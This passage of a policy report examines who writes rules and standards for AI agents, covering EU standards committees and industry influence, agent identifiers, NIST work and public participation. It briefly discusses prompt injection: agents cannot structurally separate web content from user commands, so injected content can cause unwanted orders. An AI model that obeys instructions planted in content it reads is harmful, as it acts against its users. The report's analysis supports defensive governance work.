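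Few AI specialists work for governments. Reuel and colleagues cite 2017 data showing that fewer than 1 percent of people with US doctorates in AI went into government. The figure is old, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes since then, but the EU still has only a few dozen people to evaluate models.

Standards bodies can lack expertise too. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares those institutes with the international committee on AI run by ISO and IEC, the two organisations behind ISO/IEC 42001. It concludes that most of the committee's members lack deep technical knowledge of AI. The committee had published 31 AI standards and was developing 35 more.

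In *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kolt argues that technical governance needs legal knowledge as much as legal frameworks need technical expertise. An engineer can build a way to reverse an agent's purchase, but contract law determines whether the purchase bound the customer.

### Tools that computer science lacks

Technical experts can't supply everything a rule might demand. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that the field has no mature abstractions for programs that decide what to do while running. An abstraction is a simplified unit that lets programmers reason about a complicated system. Operating systems, for example, treat each running program as a "process" that they can isolate, limit and stop. Foster distinguishes a process, which "executes a program", from an agent, which "pursues a goal".

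A tester can inspect an ordinary program's instructions before it goes on sale. An agent's plan doesn't exist until someone gives the agent a task, so the tester can examine only the software that will generate the plan. The same amount of testing therefore gives less assurance about an agent than about a conventional program. This complicates laws like the AI Act, which requires providers to assess high-risk systems before selling them.

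Permissions are also too crude. An operating system records which user a program is working for and checks each operation, but Foster writes that no existing abstraction represents authority that depends on a goal. The Miami assistant might need to search its user's email for the name of the hotel from the last trip. A developer can give it permission to read email, and can make that permission expire, but has no good way to limit the permission to finding the hotel.

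Foster sees prompt injection as a symptom of a more lasting problem. An agent processes web pages with the same mechanism it uses for its user's instructions, so nothing in its structure separates information from commands. A law requiring agents to take orders only from their users would assume a separation that the software doesn't have.

Foster expects computer scientists to close these gaps by extending existing work, which fits NIST's decision to build on established identity standards. The argument is mostly conceptual, and Foster acknowledges that systematic studies of how deployed agents fail are still developing and that better abstractions alone won't resolve questions of governance and accountability. A simpler step in the meantime is for a computer scientist on a drafting committee to warn the others when a clause requires something nobody can yet check. The committee could then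 require something a company can demonstrate, such as a spending cap enforced outside the model.

### How agent identifiers reached official documents

The agent identifier is a useful test of how much academic proposals influence official rules. Shavit and colleagues suggested it in December 2023, and Chan and colleagues developed it in two papers in 2024. Similar ideas appeared in the EU's code of practice in July 2025, Singapore's framework in January 2026, and NIST's concept paper in February and its tenets in October.

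The EU code has the clearest link to the research, because two of its vice-chairs, Anderljung and Rajkumar, had co-written *Visibility into AI Agents* and so knew the proposal well. Their role doesn't establish who wrote the passage on identifying agents, or whether the code would have mentioned identifiers without them.

The connection to NIST is weaker. Booth and three colleagues, all at NIST, wrote the concept paper, and their project started with a company's own agents, while Chan and colleagues were mainly concerned with outside agents. One of the four spoke about the paper at an industry conference in November 2026. Galluzzo's (2026) summary of that talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, presents identity as a way to manage data exposure, unauthorised actions, compliance failures and unpredictable behaviour, whereas Chan and colleagues wanted visibility.

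NIST's August post suggests another origin, describing many of the difficulties with agents as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". Security engineers were giving programs their own identities before AI agents became common, and anyone who needs to know which program did something is likely to think of naming programs.

The 2024 papers may have influenced NIST, but the resemblance doesn't show that they did. A citation, a comment among the 600 emails or an account from one of the drafters would be better evidence. The evidence that the idea reached other scholars is clearer. Raji and Bashir included *Visibility into AI Agents* in their selection of 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agents from 2020 to 2025.

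### Who employs the drafters

Many people who understand AI agents work for the companies that build them, and those companies may benefit from lenient rules. Reuel and colleagues warn that standards bodies risk capture when they rely on the industry that the rules apply to.

The most detailed figures come from Europe and concern AI in general. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Once the European Commission approves such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standards are voluntary, but most firms can't realistically ignore this incentive, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

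CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched online for people who said they took part and found 143. The numbers below come from the group's *Bias baked in* (2025).

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
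| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current representatives. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Companies can also set the starting point for a text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, which favours those who already have an internal policy to submit.

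The European Commission disagrees about the committee's balance. In February 2026 it cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025, as evidence that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. In January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that industry still had a majority.

Both counts have weaknesses. Corporate Europe Observatory could find only people who mention the committee online, and consultants may have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership. The Commission holds no official statistics and gave no exact figures from the questionnaire, whose results are on a platform that outsiders can't open.

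Much of the disagreement could come from how each count treats consultants. Without them, companies account for only 38 percent of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found. If the questionnaire classed consultants as independent experts, the same committee could have a corporate majority in one count but not the other. Neither label is right for every consultant, since one may work for Microsoft and another for a hospital. Outsiders can't tell who a consultant works for, because consultants don't have to name their clients.

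There seems to be no comparable count for the groups that write agent protocols, although the holders of the Agentic AI Foundation's guaranteed board seats and the Model Context Protocol's lead roles are publicly known.

### Disclosing interests

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the committee's experts, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It proposed rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission.

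The Commission answered that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so applying the same rule to the committee would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know who employs each member. The Commission said only that publishing the membership would first require an assessment of the effect on the standards bodies' business model. It also said it had to refuse access to drafting papers to protect those bodies' commercial interests.

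In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on this in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The EU's highest court had ruled that the public must have access to finished and approved standards, but had not decided whether that extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho considered these issues significant because the standards become part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights.

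The case ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies to be more open. Requiring members to name their employers, and consultants to name their clients, would let companies keep contributing while helping others judge their advice.

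### Value judgements in technical rules

A committee can decide questions of fairness and risk while appearing to settle technical details. For example, the AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable", which measurement alone can't determine. Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every step a standard might list for detecting and addressing bias without removing the harm.

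Rules for agents raise the same problem. Suppose a committee is writing a standard for software that blocks orders caused by prompt injection. In an invented test of 10,000 orders, prompt injection caused 100. A strict setting blocks 90 of those 100 but also 500 orders that customers wanted, while a lenient setting blocks 60 of the 100 and 50 that customers wanted.

A computer scientist can measure both settings and try to design a better one. But whether stopping 30 more fraudulent orders is worth blocking 450 more genuine ones depends on how large the orders are, how easily customers can reverse them and who pays for the mistakes. A standard that required the strict setting would hide this choice from anyone who hadn't seen the test. The committee could instead publish the test results for both settings and leave the decision to a regulator, who has to justify it in public.

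Reuel and colleagues reject techno-solutionism, the belief that technology alone can solve social and political problems. Their argument for hiring technical people therefore doesn't depend on those people making the value judgements.

### Mixing technical and legal knowledge

Engineers who write standards often have to avoid legal questions. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), guidelines at ISO/IEC, CEN and CENELEC prohibit standards from addressing legal compliance, to avoid barriers to trade. The Commission also checks that a standard for the AI Act doesn't interpret the law, so engineers must write tests for a legal duty without saying what the duty means.

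The European Commission decided that companies can't use the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the standard and the Act have different aims and different concepts of risk. A company that adopts 42001 for its agents will still need to do more to comply with the Act.

One remedy is to have lawyers and engineers work together from the start. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 and help its experts understand the Act, but they don't draft the standards. The EU's code of practice went further by putting a law professor and several computer scientists jointly in charge of drafting.

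Research on agents mixes disciplines less. Raji and Bashir list the discipline behind almost all of the 21 papers they cover. Seven come from computer science or engineering alone, two from law alone, and only two explicitly combine law and computer science. They label five others "interdisciplinary", including *Visibility into AI Agents*.

They also describe only one of the 21 papers as empirical. This weakens the claim that computer scientists contribute measurements, at least in the academic literature on governance. The strongest measurements of agents so far, such as the AI Agent Index and the US government's hijacking tests, are not in the sample.

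### Including the people affected

Engineers and lawyers don't necessarily know how an agent's mistakes harm the people affected. Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people on JTC 21, of whom only 13 came from civil society. Singapore's framework and the US incident practices also seem to have had little input from the people affected.

People who represent the public can usually take part only if someone pays for their time. National standards bodies charge membership fees, and the work takes years. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent small companies, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standard-setting. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman lists the average yearly amounts, which cover all standards work, not just AI.

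| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Role in AI standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the group working on risk management and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Trade unions | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

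The four together receive about €4.2 million a year. The money has let three of them take an active part in the committee, and two lead groups. But the Commission reports that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a lack of skills in standardisation.

No similar arrangement seems to exist for agent protocols. The US National Science Foundation's funding for open-source work helps the engineers who write the protocols. A consumer group that wanted the Model Context Protocol to require confirmation before payments would have to find its own programmer to build the prototype.

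### What professional bodies have stated

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a large international society for computing professionals. Its Europe Technology Policy Committee published a brief on AI agents on 29 October 2025. ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) summarises the brief's recommendations. The committee considers the AI Act a strong foundation but wants the EU to amend and add to it. It also wants controls that work while an agent is running, which is a sensible response to Foster's point that testers can't examine an agent's plan in advance.

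The brief defines agentic AI as systems that can set or refine plans and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. This is better than the New South Wales guide's definition because it includes agents that don't learn. But the committee lists "adaptive learning" among agents' distinctive traits, and legislators who copied that list into a law would repeat the guide's mistake of requiring learning. Some of the dangers the brief covers, such as economic displacement and environmental harm, also require expertise from outside computing.

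The brief doesn't commit ACM as a whole. Only ACM's Council or Executive Committee can adopt an official policy statement, and ACM attributes documents like this one to the committee that produced them. The EU amended the AI Act nine months later but did not add a category for agents.

### How an individual can take part

The easiest way to comment on American work is to email the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, about its agent identity project. In Europe, each draft standard goes through a public enquiry before the national standards bodies vote on it. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone in a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can comment, even if they aren't a member of a standards body.

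| Route | What it takes | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent identity project | An email | The designs NIST will publish for companies to copy |
| Public enquiry on a European standard | A comment while the enquiry is open | The wording before the final vote |
| National standards body | Usually a fee, and time for meetings | The draft itself, from an early stage |
| IETF mailing list | Free | Protocols such as OAuth and Web Bot Auth |
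| Model Context Protocol proposal | A sponsor and a working prototype | The protocol's rules |

Corporate Europe Observatory's findings suggest that starting early helps, because the first text submitted often becomes the basis for discussion. ETUC reports that JTC 21 now strictly limits the time for dealing with comments, so a short comment that quotes the clause, proposes new wording and describes a test probably has a better chance than a long essay.

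People without a technical background can also contribute. A shop assistant who handles refunds could describe cases that an agent would get wrong, and an engineer could turn them into tests. Computer scientists who want to do more can work for a government. Reuel and colleagues describe both part-time and full-time ways to do this, so researchers can advise officials without giving up their jobs.
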